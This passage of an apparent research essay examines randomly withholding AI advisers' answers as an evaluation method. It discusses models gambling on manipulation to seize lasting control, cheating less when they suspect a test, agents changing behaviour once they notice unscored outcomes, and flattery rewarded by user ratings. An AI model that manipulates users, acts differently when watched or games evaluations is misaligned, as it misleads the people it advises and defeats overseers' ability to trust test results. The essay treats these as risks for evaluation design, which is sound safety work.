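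As Christiano points out, a model can't save its good behaviour for training if the random draw comes after its answer. But a model disposed to manipulate people could still gamble that its answer won't be erased. Let G be what the model gains if people read a manipulative answer, and L what it loses if the answer is erased and training corrects it. With an erasure rate of 1%, the model gains on average from manipulation if 0.99G is greater than 0.01L, which means L is less than 99 times G. Training would probably correct small manipulations repeated hundreds of times. But if a single answer could give the model lasting control, one gamble with a 99% chance of success would be enough, because later corrections wouldn't matter.

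### Models that suspect a test

Random draws on real cases have become more useful as models have become better at recognising artificial tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a quick experiment with two versions of Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, on a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice, a pseudonymous researcher, calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task.

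Anthropic has looked for the same thing inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the company's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a choice it made. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

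A developer can't correct test results by assuming that models always behave better when they suspect a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

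If the draw happens after the model writes its output, the developer doesn't have to make this correction, because the scored answers are a random sample of answers to real questions. Any suspicion the model had when it wrote them was equally common among the answers people read. Close monitoring is becoming a less reliable alternative. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

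The protection ends once the model can see the result of the draw. An adviser that writes one answer can't see the result before the episode ends, but an agent that sends emails and waits for replies would soon notice that nobody was answering, and could then behave differently. The operator would have to score only what the agent did before the draw, and would miss any harm it would have done later in the task.

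### Ratings from people the adviser has persuaded

Many chatbots learn partly from their users' ratings, and those users have read the answers they rate. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this addition had helped weaken the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

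OpenAI tried the update on a small share of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Comparing even fairly chosen groups of users couldn't reveal the problem, because the model was flattering the same people who judged its answers.

Later research suggests that this is a general weakness of user ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, flattering answers about personal conflicts left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. Participants still rated those answers higher and trusted the model more.

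Withholding helps if the answer can be judged without relying on anyone's opinion of it. When someone asks a chatbot whether a rash is dangerous, the operator could occasionally hide the answer, send the person to a doctor, and compare the hidden answer with the doctor's diagnosis. The chatbot would then gain nothing by flattering the person. The same approach works for forecasts, and for any question where an expert can record an independent answer first.

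Randomly withholding answers can't help when someone has to read an answer to judge it, as with a business plan or comforting advice. The operator could show the answer to independent experts instead of the user, and the experts would at least be less open to personal flattery. But a powerful adviser might write arguments that persuade the experts too, and hiding the answer from the user wouldn't prevent this.

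Withholding a single answer also can't undo earlier persuasion. Suppose an adviser predicts its users' considered judgements, much as Christiano's system predicts what a person would say if consulted. If a year of conversations with it has convinced a woman that her doctors are incompetent, she would write that in an erased episode, even without seeing the adviser's latest answer, and the adviser would get a high score for predicting it. To get a judgement free of that influence, the operator would have to ask people who had never used the adviser, and they will be harder to find as more people use it.
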